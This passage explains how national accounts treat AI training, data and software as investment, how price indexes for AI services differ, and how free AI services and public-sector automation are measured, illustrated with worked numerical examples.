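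Compensation is 320, depreciation 220, the normal return 240 and pure profit 220, all the same as in case A, but the additional 120 of profit now comes entirely from lower pay. The difference appears only in the employment and wage figures, where 72 people have jobs instead of 52 and a clerk earns about 4.3 instead of 6.

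## Counting AI models, software and data as investment

Depreciation, profit and labor's share all depend on which spending statisticians count as investment. They count spending as investment if the firm will use what it buys or makes in production for more than a year, and as a current cost otherwise. This rule is harder to apply to an AI model that a company trains for itself than to a delivery van, because the model is never sold and so has no sale price.

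### A training run, counted both ways

In a variant of the clerks' economy, before any clerk loses a job, the firm spends 50 training a model for its own use. It pays researchers 20 and rents computing time for 30 from a domestic company that buys nothing from anyone else. Pay in the two companies totals 600.

| | Training as a current cost | Training as investment |
|---|---|---|
| Sales of consumer goods | 1,000 | 1,000 |
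| plus model made for own use | 0 | 50 |
| minus rented computing time | 30 | 30 |
| = the firm's value added | 970 | 1,020 |
| plus the computing company's value added | 30 | 30 |
| = GDP | 1,000 | 1,050 |
| Compensation | 600 | 600 |
| Gross operating surplus | 400 | 450 |
| Labor share of GDP | 60% | 57.1% |

In the first column, training is a cost of making consumer goods. In the second, the model is a second product, which the firm keeps. Pay is the same in both columns and surplus is the remainder, so the additional 50 all goes to surplus and labor's share falls by almost 3 points. The owners have a model that cost 50 to make, rather than another 50 in cash.

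Net figures may not change. If the firm trains a similar model every year and its older models lose 50 a year in value, depreciation rises from 100 to 150. NDP is then 900 and labor's share of it is 67 percent in both columns. But while spending on models grows, investment exceeds depreciation, and labor's net share falls too.

Only part of what an AI company spends is investment. The electricity and computing time it uses to answer customers' questions with a finished model are current costs, because they go into producing this year's sales. The cost of training a model that its owner stops using after ten months would, strictly, also be a current cost, however large it was.

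When a company trains AI models on its own chips, GDP counts part of the chips' cost twice. The chips count as investment when the company buys them. As they wear out, part of their cost goes into the value of the models they train, which also count as investment. NDP avoids this double counting because it subtracts the chips' depreciation.

### AI and data in the 2025 standard

The 2008 version of the international standard does not mention AI. The United Nations' *Digitalisation*, a draft chapter for the 2025 version, encourages countries to report AI separately within software. A robot or car with AI built in still counts as equipment.

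This change makes AI easier to see in the accounts but should have little effect on GDP, since software already counts as investment. Brookings' *Counting AI* argues that most of what firms spend on building models, curating datasets and writing prompt libraries still counts as a current cost. That claim fits datasets better than models. It seems too strong for models because the existing software class already covers AI, according to the Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts' *Improving the visibility of Artificial Intelligence in the national accounts*.

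The new standard changes GDP through its treatment of data. Under the old standard, a database that a firm built for sale was an asset, but data that it gathered for its own use was not. BEA's *Reclassifying Own-Account Data as a Capital Asset* gives this inconsistency as a reason for the change. Data now counts as a produced asset if someone has recorded, organized and stored it in digital form and it brings an economic benefit in production. A shop's record of a customer's taste in shoes can therefore qualify, but the facts it records are not themselves an asset.

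The one-year rule also applies to data, and much data fails it. The United Nations' draft gives behavioral data for targeted advertising as an example of short-lived data. Statisticians should treat the cost of such data as a current cost if they can separate it. Otherwise, they may count all the data as investment and assume a short average life.

Training data could easily count twice, once as data and once as part of the model, so the working group recommended excluding the cost of the data when valuing AI that a firm makes for itself. The United Nations' draft allows an exception for data that a firm assembles for a single AI program and cannot reuse. But a company that sells its AI will set a price that covers the training data, so the same model could have a higher value in the accounts of a firm that bought it than in those of a firm that built it.

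Some AI programs also improve as people use them. The draft counts no investment for this, on the grounds that the cost is probably small, but says a long service life is appropriate for many such programs. For models that companies soon replace, a long service life could make depreciation too low and NDP too high.

How a firm's spending on AI is recorded depends on the contract. Pay-per-use cloud services are current costs, but a software license for more than a year is an asset of the user. A one-year license that renews automatically is also treated as an asset, for practical reasons. If half of the 200 that the firm in case A pays for its AI service were the fee for such a license, GDP would be 1,100 instead of 1,000 and labor's share would be 29 percent instead of 32, even though the firm would be using the same software in the same way. If the licenses also lost 100 in value each year,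 NDP would still be 780.

The OECD's *Investment* does not expect data under these rules for enough countries until around 2030, and notes that AI investment has no standard definition yet.

### Valuing software by what it cost

Most firms never sell the software and data they make for themselves, so statisticians usually value these assets by adding up the costs of making them: pay, purchased inputs and the use of capital. Pay is the easiest of these to observe, so statisticians often estimate the pay of the people who do the work and multiply it by a factor that covers the other costs.

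AI can make this shortcut inaccurate. Suppose a firm pays its programmers 100 to write software and has other costs of 100. Statisticians value the software at twice the programmers' pay, or 200. The next year the firm uses AI to write the same software with half the programmers. Pay falls to 50, and statisticians who still double it record an investment of 100.

The true cost has fallen much less. If the other costs are still 100 and the AI service costs 30, the software costs 180. Adding the AI bill to the old formula gives only 130, because the formula also halves the other costs.

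The mistake can even reverse the change in labor's share. Suppose this software is the only investment in an economy with a GDP of 1,000 and pay of 600, the displaced programmers stay idle, and the AI provider is a domestic company with no employees:

| | Before | After, software at its true cost | After, software at twice pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Investment in software | 200 | 180 | 100 |
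| GDP | 1,000 | 980 | 900 |
| Compensation | 600 | 550 | 550 |
| Labor share | 60% | 56% | 61% |

Workers lose 50 and owners gain 30, yet labor's share rises in the last column, so anyone looking for automation in the income accounts would conclude that it had not happened.

Even a complete list of costs measures value imperfectly. A useless model and an excellent one enter the accounts at the same value if each cost 50. Brookings raises a related problem, in which fine-tuning makes a model twice as useful but its recorded cost stays flat. Whether real investment then rises depends on the price index.

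### BEA's estimates for in-house data

BEA has already tried out the new treatment of data. Santiago Calderón (2026), in *Toward Economics Statistics On*, estimates how much American businesses and governments invested in data for their own use from 1997 to 2024. The core of the method is

investment in data = cost factor × sum over occupations of (share of time spent producing data × pay).

The time shares come mainly from a sample of online job advertisements. For each occupation that plausibly produces lasting data, the share is the proportion of advertisements that ask for relevant skills, such as digitization or database management. It is 90 percent for data entry keyers, 60 percent for database administrators and 40 percent for data scientists. Analyzing data does not count as producing it, and the shares also exclude time spent on research or software because the accounts already count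 it elsewhere. If 40 percent of an occupation's time goes to data but 20 percent of its members mainly do research, the share drops to 32 percent.

The cost factor, roughly 2, is the ratio of output to labor costs in data processing and computer programming, averaged over ten years. Data loses a third of its remaining value each year, the rate BEA also uses for software.

By this method, investment in data grew from $205 billion in 1997 to $875 billion in 2024. An earlier estimate by Santiago Calderón and Rassier (2022), for the business sector alone, reached $186 billion in 2021. The new figure is more than four times as large. It is for a later year and includes government, but these differences are unlikely to explain most of the gap, so the level of investment in data is very uncertain.

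The programmers' problem also affects this method. Data entry keyers have the highest time share of any occupation, and their work is an obvious candidate for automation. If AI replaced half of them, recorded investment would fall even if firms collected as much data as before. The cost factor would correct this only slowly. In the programmers' example, the ratio of total cost to pay jumps from 2 to 3.6, but a ten-year average of that ratio would be 2.16 in the first year and would not reach 3.6 until the tenth.

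Counting data as investment raises average annual GDP growth between 2002 and 2024 from 2.14 to 2.21 percent. The effect is small because investment in data was already large in 2002 and did not grow much faster than the rest of the economy.

The effect on the level of GDP is bigger. The addition would have been nearly 3 percent of 2024 GDP, which was about $29 trillion. None of it goes to compensation, so a labor share of around 50 percent would be about 1.4 points lower. Someone comparing labor shares published before and after the change could mistake the drop for income moving from workers to owners. BEA plans to extend the estimates to earlier years, which should allow comparisons on the same basis.

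Samuels, Santiago Calderón and Garner (2026), in *The Impact of Capitalizing Data on Productivity Growth in the U.S*, put the same estimates into the official growth accounts. Data then appears twice, as a new output when firms produce it and as a new capital input when they use it:

| Contribution to annual growth, 2002–2024, in percentage points | Published accounts | With in-house data |
|---|---|---|
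| Capital | 0.96 | 1.08 |
| Labor | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| TFP | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Total growth | 2.20 | 2.28 |

Counting data as investment raises output growth, but it raises capital's contribution by more, so TFP growth is slightly lower. Some of the growth previously attributed to better technology came from firms' use of uncounted data. The largest downward revisions to TFP growth were in oil and gas extraction, computer systems design, computer and electronic products, and publishing. In education and legal services, TFP growth rose because newly counted output grew faster than newly counted inputs.

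*Data, Intangible Capital, and Productivity* suggests another way data can slow TFP growth. It estimates that about half of all intangible capital in nine European countries is essentially data. Firms can keep proprietary data to themselves more easily than many other kinds of knowledge, so less of the benefit spreads to others. In the paper's model, data capital raises labor productivity, but this exclusivity reduces TFP growth.

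### Intellectual property and labor's falling share

Counting an asset like the training run as investment lowers labor's share once. The share declines over a long period only if investment in such assets keeps growing faster than the economy, as it has in the United States. Software, research and artistic works grew from 8 percent of all investment in 1947 to 27 percent in 2017.

Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng (2020), in *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital*, conclude that counting software, research and artistic originals as investment explains the entire decline in the American labor share over 90 years. Their 2019 version describes how they started from the current accounts and reversed BEA's 1999 and 2013 decisions to treat them this way. They subtracted business investment in these assets, and government and nonprofit depreciation on them, from both capital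 income and total income.

This investment added 0.9 percent to the value added of business in 1947 and 5.1 percent, or $829 billion, in 2017. Firms made about three-quarters of it in-house, and BEA mostly values this in-house production at cost plus a markup. With the investment included, labor's share falls from 54.2 percent in 1947 to about 51 percent in 2017. Without it, the share averages 54.2 percent and has no trend. These levels are lower than in most series because the total includes income from consumer durables and government capital. Research accounts for the decline before the 1980s and software for the decline since.

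The result also holds for corporations alone, and for the years 1975 to 2010 that Karabarbounis and Neiman studied. It therefore seriously challenges the usual explanations for the decline, such as automation, imports and markups, but does not rule them out. Suppose a firm moves 50 of its payroll from clerks to programmers, who write software that will do the clerks' work. If software counts as a current cost, labor's share stays the same because total pay is unchanged. If software counts as investment, the share falls because the same payroll now also gives the owners a lasting asset. Undoing the accounting change would therefore hide this automation.

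Much depends on who earns the income from the software. BEA assigns all of it to capital, and Koh and colleagues stress that the decline rests on this assumption. They write χ for the part that belongs to capital, so that

labor share = [compensation + (1 − χ) × investment in intellectual property] ÷ GDP,

leaving aside government and nonprofits. BEA's method sets χ at 1. In the training-run example that gives 57.1 percent. If χ were 0.4, so that workers earned 30 of the model's 50, labor's share would be 630 out of 1,050, or 60 percent again.

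χ may be below 1 because founders and employees often accept low pay in exchange for shares. They own an average of 52 percent of startups at an early stage of raising money, and even in very successful startups at later stages they own 36 percent. BEA's compensation figures leave out one common type of employee stock option.

That is good evidence that χ is less than 1, but we can't infer from startups how far below 1 it is for the whole economy. Large established companies also make a great deal of software, and outside shareholders own a much larger part of them than of startups. Founders can also receive shares in return for money they invested, not just for their work. Labor's share probably fell by less than the official accounts show, and how much less depends on how much of the gains from software went to the people who made it.

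### The productivity J-curve

Even the 2025 standard will leave out much of what firms spend on adopting AI. The OECD's list of the standard's asset types has no entry for reorganizing work or training staff. These uncounted investments may be growing quickly. Channels TV's *AI Boom Drives Intangible Investment to Record Level* (2026) reports estimates from the World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency, that investment in organizational capital grew by 4.9 percent a year in real terms from 2013 to 2023, compared with 7.3 percent for software and databases, which the accounts do count.

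Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, model how measured productivity changes when a major new technology requires investments of this kind. At first, firms use labor and capital to build assets that statisticians do not count as output, so measured productivity is too low. It is too high later, when the assets help produce goods but statisticians do not count them as inputs. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

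A hypothetical economy uses labor and ordinary capital worth 1,000 a year. In the second year, it moves a tenth of these from making goods to reorganizing work around AI, at a cost of 100. In the third year, all of the labor and capital goes back to making goods, and the new organization contributes another 60, of which 50 covers its depreciation and 10 is a normal return.

| | Year 1 | Year 2: reorganizing | Year 3: using the result |
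|---|---|---|---|
| Goods produced | 1,000 | 900 | 1,060 |
| Uncounted investment | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Labor and ordinary capital | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Uncounted capital services | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Measured TFP | 100 | 90 | 106 |
| True TFP | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Measured TFP falls by 10 percent and then jumps by almost 18 percent, although true TFP never changes. The economy made an ordinary investment that earned an ordinary return, but the measured changes would make AI look first like a waste of resources and then like a breakthrough.

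Measured TFP is too low when uncounted investment outweighs the services of uncounted capital, and too high in the opposite case. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that, after adjusting for intangible assets related to computer hardware and software, the American TFP level at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than official measures showed. BEA's correction for data slightly lowers TFP growth instead, because in those estimates the services of the data count for more than the growth in its production.

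The J-curve is a reason not to treat weak TFP growth in the early years of AI as proof that little has been saved. But a failed reorganization lowers measured TFP in the same way, so the J-curve can also be used to excuse a technology that does not work. Records of the hours staff spend on retraining and redesigning their work would show how much time firms had put in, but only later output could show whether they had built anything useful.

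## Setting a price index for AI services

Once statisticians have decided which AI spending counts as output, they need a price index to convert that spending into volume. If spending on a service doubles while its price halves, the volume has quadrupled. For most products, the choice between reasonable indexes changes a year's growth only a little, but for AI it can change the measured volume by a factor of fifteen.

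### Price per token

AI companies usually charge developers by the token, a fragment of text about the size of a short word. The rate is usually higher for tokens the model generates than for tokens the customer sends. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models. In 2025 buyers there paid an average of about $1 per million tokens sent and $2 to $4 per million generated, with no clear trend.

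Deflating by that average would measure AI output by the amount of text. Wrong answers would count as much as right ones, and a model that gave the same answer in half the words would appear to produce half as much.

Statistical agencies often use a matched-model index, which follows the price of each product from month to month and never compares one product with another. The Bureau of Labor Statistics prices consumer software this way (Zhu 2026, *The Price of Intelligence*). The method works when a better new product forces sellers to cut the price of the old one, but AI companies with proprietary models rarely do that. Anthropic, for example, introduced Claude 4 Sonnet at nearly the same price as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A customer who switches gets a better model for the same money, and the index records no change. Zhu found that matched-model indexes for AI fell by only 7 percent a year from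 January 2025 to July 2026.

### Price at a fixed test score

To account for improvements in AI models, researchers compare prices at the same score on standard tests, called benchmarks. The simplest method tracks the price of the cheapest model that reaches a given score. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost 30 cents per question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, the same score cost 0.04 cents per question. Across five benchmarks, the cost of a given score fell by about 92 percent a year. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimate an annual fall of 80 to 90 percent.

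A hedonic index uses all the models on sale instead of only the cheapest. It estimates how much more buyers pay for a more capable model, and then removes that amount from the change in average prices:

change in index = change in average log price − (price of capability × change in average capability).

Zhu combined 4,605 benchmark scores into one scale of capability. The average log price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year, but their greater capability was worth 0.58 a year, so the log of the index fell by 0.51 a year, or about 40 percent. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) estimates a fall of about 70 percent a year. In both studies the fall comes from new models, while the prices of models that stay on sale barely move.

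These indexes treat models with equal scores as equally useful, but buyers do not seem to. Demirer and colleagues found that open-source models, which any company can download and run, cost about 87 percent less than proprietary models with similar scores. Yet they accounted for only about a quarter of usage on OpenRouter in December 2025. Either the tests don't measure something that buyers value, or buyers underrate the cheaper models.

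Test scores can also rise because a model has seen the questions in training. Six of the ten benchmarks that link older and newer models on Zhu's scale showed signs of this. Removing those six hardly changed the ranking of models, but it reduced the estimated price fall from 40 to 29 percent a year, because a price index also depends on how much better one model is than another. With all ten benchmarks, a different correction for error in the scores gave a fall of about 53 percent, and no correction gave 59 percent. All of the main index's decline also came in 2025, with no fall in the first seven months of 2026, so even the better-measured rates are a poor basis for a forecast.

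### Price per completed task

The firm in the clerks' economy wants finished clerical work and has no use for tokens or test scores that don't lead to it. The price per completed task is therefore the closest of the three prices to the cost that determines resource saving.

The cost of completing a task can move in the opposite direction from the price per token. According to Epoch AI, a research group, reaching about 27 percent on a hard mathematics benchmark took 43 million generated tokens in April 2025 and 5 million with a newer model in December. The total cost fell by about two-thirds, though each token cost nearly three times as much. In a hypothetical example from the business school IMD (2026), a unit of AI work becomes 90 percent cheaper, but a job that took one unit now takes 50, so the cost of the job rises from $1 to $5.

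A per-task index is accurate only if the task and the quality of the result stay the same. If the 50 units produce a much better report than the single unit did, part of the extra $4 pays for quality. The cost should also include failed attempts and the pay of whoever checks the work, neither of which appears in AI companies' price lists.

The data for such an index hardly exist. Zhu multiplied each model's price by the tokens it used on a fixed set of tasks and got results ranging from a steep fall to a steep rise. None was statistically distinguishable from no change. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which he had to apply to every earlier month.

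All three kinds of index use selling prices. If an AI company sells below cost, as in the earlier variant of case B, each index can fall even if producing the service takes no less labor or capital.

### Korinek and McKelvey's estimate

*Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) is the most ambitious attempt to measure the volume of American AI output. AI companies do not publish how much computing they do, so the estimate starts from electricity. It uses projections of data centers' power use, the mix of installed chips and each chip's power rating to calculate how many hours each type of chip ran. Multiplying those hours by the lowest contract rent for each type gives computing spending of $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. These are imputed rents, since many AI companies own their chips. A separate worldwide estimate based on chip sales is consistent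 with these figures after adjusting for geography.

Korinek and McKelvey then assume, on only anecdotal evidence, that half the computing goes to training and research and half to inference, or running finished models for users. A different constant split would change the weight of each use but not its growth rate. If companies moved computing from one use to the other during these years, the growth rates would also be wrong.

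For inference, they use prices that Demirer and colleagues collected from OpenRouter. They sort models into tiers by benchmark performance and compare the lowest price in each tier with the lowest price in that tier a month earlier. They then combine the tiers with a Fisher index, which averages the results from using the earlier and later months' weights. They add a new top tier only in its second month, so that its high initial price does not register as inflation.

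The resulting price per token falls by 97 percent a year, so a dollar buys 35 times as many tokens each year at the same performance. But models' answers to benchmark questions also became about 2.2 times as long each year. Dividing 35 by 2.2 shows that a dollar buys about 16 times as many answers each year, which means the price per answer falls by 94 percent.

Spending on inference grew 2.4-fold in 2025. Dividing that growth by different price changes shows how much depends on the index:

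| Price index | Yearly price change | Volume of inference after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Matched models (Zhu) | −7% | 2.6 times |
| Hedonic (Zhu) | −40% | 4 times |
| Quality-adjusted (Zhang and colleagues) | −70% | 8 times |
| Cheapest model in each tier (Korinek and McKelvey) | −94% | 39 times |

The rows cover different periods, so they are not strictly comparable. Even so, 94 percent looks too high as a deflator for all inference. It applies the price of the cheapest model in each tier to everyone's spending, although many buyers pay far more for models with the same scores. Zhu also tracked the cheapest models above two levels of capability and found that their prices fell only 37 and 57 percent a year in 2025 and 2026. The correction for longer answers may err in the other direction, because newer models can need fewer tokens to reach a fixed score, as in the mathematics example.

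For training, Korinek and McKelvey use an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given performance by about two-thirds a year. Physical computing capacity also tripled each year, so the volume of training grew about ninefold a year. The combined volume of inference and training grew about 24-fold in 2025.

### An "AI GDP" of $31 trillion

Korinek and McKelvey also imagine that all data centers and AI laboratories stand on an island. The island imports electricity and human labor, exports AI services to everyone else, and invests in models for its own future use. What it produces minus what it imports is "AI GDP":

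| Billions of current dollars | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for training | 18.5 | 109.6 |
| plus AI services | 27.7 | 164.4 |
| minus electricity | 2.3 | 11.9 |
| minus pay | 1.9 | 11.3 |
| = AI GDP | 41.9 | 250.7 |

Korinek and McKelvey calculate the figures for AI services by adding a 50 percent markup, based on AI companies' margins, to the computing cost of inference. Because they subtract pay, their total resembles gross operating surplus more than GDP. For the AI company in case A, their total would be 180, although the company adds 200 to GDP.

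AI GDP in 2025 comes to $31 trillion in 2023 dollars, more than the $29 trillion that the whole American economy produced in 2024. This figure values 2025 output at prices from 2023, when the same performance cost hundreds of times as much and nobody would have bought that volume. Running the same index backward values the AI output of 2023, worth $42 billion at the time, at only about $0.34 billion in 2025 prices. AI was never larger than the rest of the economy, and the $31 trillion figure does not measure how much income it generates.

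AI GDP also counts firms' intermediate purchases of AI as exports from the island, so it cannot be added to ordinary GDP, even in current dollars.

### When a cheaper AI service changes GDP

Because firms buy much of the AI output, a wrong AI deflator may not affect total real GDP. Suppose a firm sells consumer goods for 1,000 and buys AI services for 200 from a domestic company, as in case A. A year later both amounts are the same, but the price of the AI service has halved, so the firm gets twice as much of it. If statisticians miss the price fall, they record real AI output of 200 and real value added of 800 at the firm. If they catch it, they record 400 and 600. Real GDP is 1,000 either way, but the split between the two industries changes.

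The result differs when the service does not go into another domestic product:

| Use of the AI service | Real GDP if statisticians miss the price fall | Real GDP if they catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic firm's current cost | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Sold to households | 1,200 | 1,400 |
| Exported | 1,200 | 1,400 |
| Counted as investment | 1,200 | 1,400 |
| Imported by the firm | 800 | 600 |

In each row, the country also produces the consumer goods worth 1,000. In the last row, missing the price fall makes GDP too high, because statisticians subtract too small a volume of imports. More accurate AI price indexes would therefore not always raise measured growth.

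The deflator could currently matter most for investment, because the accounts treat lasting software as an asset. Brookings warns that official price indexes for software are often too coarse or slow to capture AI's improvement. But the competition that makes new models better value also makes old ones worth less. National accountants usually depreciate software by 33 to 55 percent a year, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model version lost 96 percent of its share of OpenRouter revenue within a year. They estimate that net investment in model versions is only a seventh to a quarter of gross investment. Leading versions lost market share more than income, because OpenRouter's total revenue grew so fast that a typical one still on sale after a year earned about as much as before.

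When firms use up AI services in production, improvements in the quality of those services add to real GDP only through what the firms produce. Korinek and McKelvey calculate that if the whole quality improvement passed into final output, real GDP growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025. They call this an upper bound, and it is a very high one. They estimate that buyers spent about $68 billion on AI services in 2024, or 0.2 percent of GDP, so getting the same services almost free in 2025 would have saved them no more than that. Nearly all of the 4 points would have to come from additional AI use that buyers had not thought worth the price in 2024.

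Korinek and McKelvey do not think AI mismeasurement is large enough yet to change headline growth materially. They warn that benchmark gains may not be economic gains, that people use powerful models for simple tasks, and that changes in AI companies' profit margins could distort the results. Because their estimate starts from computing, it includes free use of AI, which revenue figures miss. They propose putting such measures in a separate AI account alongside GDP.

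### The semiconductor precedent

Statisticians faced the same problem with computer chips. Official indexes tracked the prices of existing microprocessors and, as Zhu recounts, understated the fall in the price of computing performance once manufacturers stopped cutting prices on older chips. Quality-adjusted chip output grew enormously, but chips remained a modest and fairly stable share of GDP because each generation made computing performance so much cheaper.

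Korinek and McKelvey agree with earlier research that such errors, for chips and for the internet, were real but too small to explain the slowdown in American productivity growth. This is partly because intermediate purchases cancel out in total GDP. When a domestic manufacturer puts a domestic chip into a computer, failing to record the fall in the chip's price affects total GDP only if the computer's price index also omits it.

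They expect AI to be different because it can replace people. Better chips and free websites raised output only as far as human time and attention allowed, but AI might remove that limit.

The example of the clerks' economy supports their claim about the size of the gain. In case A, AI does work for 180 that used to cost 300. If the cost of 180 fell by 94 percent, to about 11, the economy would save another 169. A second 94 percent fall would save only 10, because almost all the remaining cost would then be in work that AI does not do.

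However, a larger gain does not necessarily mean a larger measurement error. Households in case A still buy the same goods, which the accounts measure as accurately as before, and if the displaced clerks make something else, the accounts measure that too. The replacement of labor inside firms is therefore not in itself a reason to think that GDP misses the gain.

The argument is stronger when AI replaces people who serve households directly. Suppose a family that paid a tax firm $100 to prepare its return switches to an AI company that does it equally well for $20. If the price index treats the two as separate products, it records no price change, and the family's real consumption of tax services appears to fall by 80 percent. A similar bias arises when firms switch to cheaper suppliers. Statisticians value much of government output by its cost, so an agency that replaces clerks with a cheaper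 AI service could appear to produce less while serving the public just as well.

An index that compares new AI only with older AI would miss the family's saving, no matter how fast the index fell. Korinek and McKelvey expect the relevant comparison to shift eventually from older models to human wages. For the family, that means comparing the AI service's price with the tax firm's fee, after checking that the two tax returns are equally good.

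## Measuring services that have no market price

Statisticians can compare the fees that the tax firm and the AI company charge. But a benefits office usually charges nothing to decide a claim, and a free chatbot charges nothing to answer a question.

Government services usually have no market price, so national accounts usually value them at cost. The UK Statistics Authority's *National Statistician’s Independent Review of the Measurement of Public Services Productivity* (2025) explains this by reference to a competitive market, where the price of a service should equal both the cost of providing it, including a normal margin, and the benefit that buyers expect from it. Cost is therefore one way to estimate the value of a service that has no price.

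Suppose an agency spends 600 on staff who decide benefit claims. It replaces half of them with an AI service that costs 200 and decides the same claims equally well. The agency now spends 300 on staff and 200 on the service, so its output valued at cost falls from 600 to 500 (16.7 percent). If the displaced staff do not find other work, GDP also falls by 100.

Real output also falls, because this method sets the volume of output equal to the volume of inputs, so measured productivity can never change. The agency has saved resources, but the accounts show it providing less. If the agency instead kept all its staff and paid them 500 in total, nominal output would still fall to 500, but real output would stay at 600 because the staff would work the same number of hours as before.

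### Counting cases

The alternative is to count the claims the agency decides. If that number stays the same, real output remains at 600 while inputs fall to 500, so productivity rises by 20 percent.

Some cases take more work than others, so the counts need weights. Britain's Office for National Statistics, or ONS, weights each activity by its cost:

output growth = sum over activities of (share of earlier cost × growth in number).

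If simple claims account for 200 of the agency's 600 in costs and appeals for 400, then 10 percent more simple claims raise output by 3.3 percent, and 10 percent more appeals raise it by 6.7 percent. The ONS then adjusts for quality where it has the data, counting a 1 percent improvement as 1 percent more output. Without this adjustment, producing twice as many units would count as doubling output even if the units were worse.

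In 2023 the ONS measured 61.9 percent of public service output by counting activities and set the rest equal to inputs. The service most like the example is the administration of social security benefits. Its inputs fell by 7.4 percent that year, probably because fewer temporary staff stayed on, while its output rose by 2.4 percent, so productivity rose by 10.6 percent. If the ONS had set this service's output equal to inputs, as it still did in mid-2023, output would have fallen by 7.4 percent.

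Immigration services show the opposite problem. Their inputs grew by 20.6 percent in 2023, mainly because of demand for asylum services, and many applicants needed unusually expensive accommodation. The ONS has no count of output for these services, so it recorded output growth of 20.6 percent too.

Much of the counted growth in benefits administration came from moving claimants from older benefits to a newer one, which is work for the agency but not necessarily more help for claimants. Cost weights also undervalue cheap services that prevent expensive problems, such as help to quit smoking, which can make a later cancer operation unnecessary. AI could make this undervaluation worse, because any activity it makes cheaper gets a smaller weight in later years.

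Quality adjustments can outweigh changes in activity. Activity in courts, prisons and related services rose by 2.9 percent in 2023, but adjusting for longer court delays, more reoffending and less safety in prisons turned this into a 4.7 percent fall in output. It is hard to know how much of a change in results is due to the service. The Productivity Institute, a British research organization, points out that exam results also depend on pupils' home lives and motivation. Yet Coyle and Poquiz expect AI's benefits in public services to come more from better results than from more cases, so leaving quality out would miss much of what AI might do.

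The full British figures take about two years to appear, and the early ones are very uncertain. The August release of ONS's *Public service productivity, quarterly, UK* (2026) puts productivity growth in 2025 at 0.9 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.3 to 3.2 percent. The early figures also exclude any change in quality after 2023. A year's gain from AI could easily go unnoticed in them.

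British GDP does not yet include the quality adjustments. According to the UK Statistics Authority, the country still follows a European standard that forbids them, although the international standard has allowed them since 2008. The UK plans to add them when it adopts the 2025 standard.

### Free answers that replace paid advice

Households can also receive services that measured consumption does not count. Suppose 1,000 families each pay an adviser $150 to answer questions about their pensions, and a year later they get equally good answers from a free chatbot. Recorded consumption falls by $150,000. If the adviser finds no other work, hours worked fall along with output, so total factor productivity (TFP) hardly changes.

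If the families spend the money on restaurant meals instead, and the adviser finds equally productive work, GDP returns to its old level. The families now have both the meals and the advice, so their consumption at the old prices has doubled to $300,000, but the accounts show no growth. A better price index could fix this for an AI service that charged a small fee, but a free service has no sales to deflate.

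National accounts record the cost of serving free users, but not as consumption. Suppose an AI company spends 30 on rented computing and 20 on engineers to answer free questions, and investors cover the loss. It has no sales, so its value added is −30 and its operating surplus is −50. The domestic company that rents out the computing adds 30 to GDP, so the total effect is zero.

Free users greatly outnumber paying ones. Coyle and Poquiz report that about 15.5 million people subscribed to ChatGPT's standard paid service in May 2025, out of an estimated 400 million weekly users. They list three ways to value free use: the cost of providing it, the price of the paid version, and the payment people would accept to go without it. Valuing it at the cost of provision would add 50 to household consumption in the example.

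### Output-saving technical change

Hulten and Nakamura (2017), in *Accounting for Growth in the Age of the Internet*, extended growth accounting to include output-saving technical change, which lets consumers get more benefit from the same purchases. They distinguish it from TFP growth, which they call resource-saving technical change.

They write *Q* for the goods people buy and *g* for the "consumption technology" that turns goods into what people actually want, so well-being depends on *g*(*Q*). Online reviews, for example, can help a shopper choose a better camera for the same money. That improves *g* and leaves *Q* unchanged. The growth formula then gains a term, as VoxEU explains:

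growth in living standards = output-saving change + TFP growth + growth from added labor and capital.

Nobody can observe well-being directly, so Hulten and Nakamura measure the new term in money. If a household spends $50,000 and would need $51,000 to live equally well without free online information, the information is worth $1,000 to that household. They call GDP plus all such amounts "expanded GDP".

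The pension advice is an example of this idea, because the families can buy less and be as well off as before. Coyle and Poquiz apply the idea to AI that gives medical or legal help, where recorded output may fall even though people do equally well or better. But Hulten and Nakamura distinguish improvements that use no resources from those that do. A chatbot requires chips, electricity and researchers, so its benefit to users is larger than the gain to society.

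### Asking people to give up AI

In *GDP-B* (the B stands for benefits), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2023) developed a way to estimate these values. They offered people money to give up a free service for a time and made some of the choices binding, so participants had a reason to answer honestly. They estimated that including Facebook would have added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to growth in American well-being between 2004 and 2017.

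Several of the same economists then applied the method to generative AI, though with hypothetical offers. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American users whether they would give up all such tools for a month in return for a random amount between $1 and $500. The share who refuse at each amount traces out a demand curve, and the area under the curve is the average value. Multiplying by the number of users and by twelve months gives the yearly consumer surplus, which is the benefit to users beyond what they pay:

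| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average value per user, per month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median value per user, per month | about $3 | about $11 |
| Users | 99 million | 115 million |
| Consumer surplus, per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* reports that the total rose to $183 billion in July 2026, based on a later survey. The value per user fell slightly after March, so all of the increase since then came from having more users.

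The total depends heavily on a minority of users, which is why the average is far above the median. Half of the users in March would have given up AI for about $11, while about 12 percent refused even $500. Counted at $500 each, that 12 percent accounts for $60 of the $124.50 average. The true average could be higher, because some people may value AI at more than $500, or lower, because some may have refused a hypothetical offer that they would accept if the money were real.

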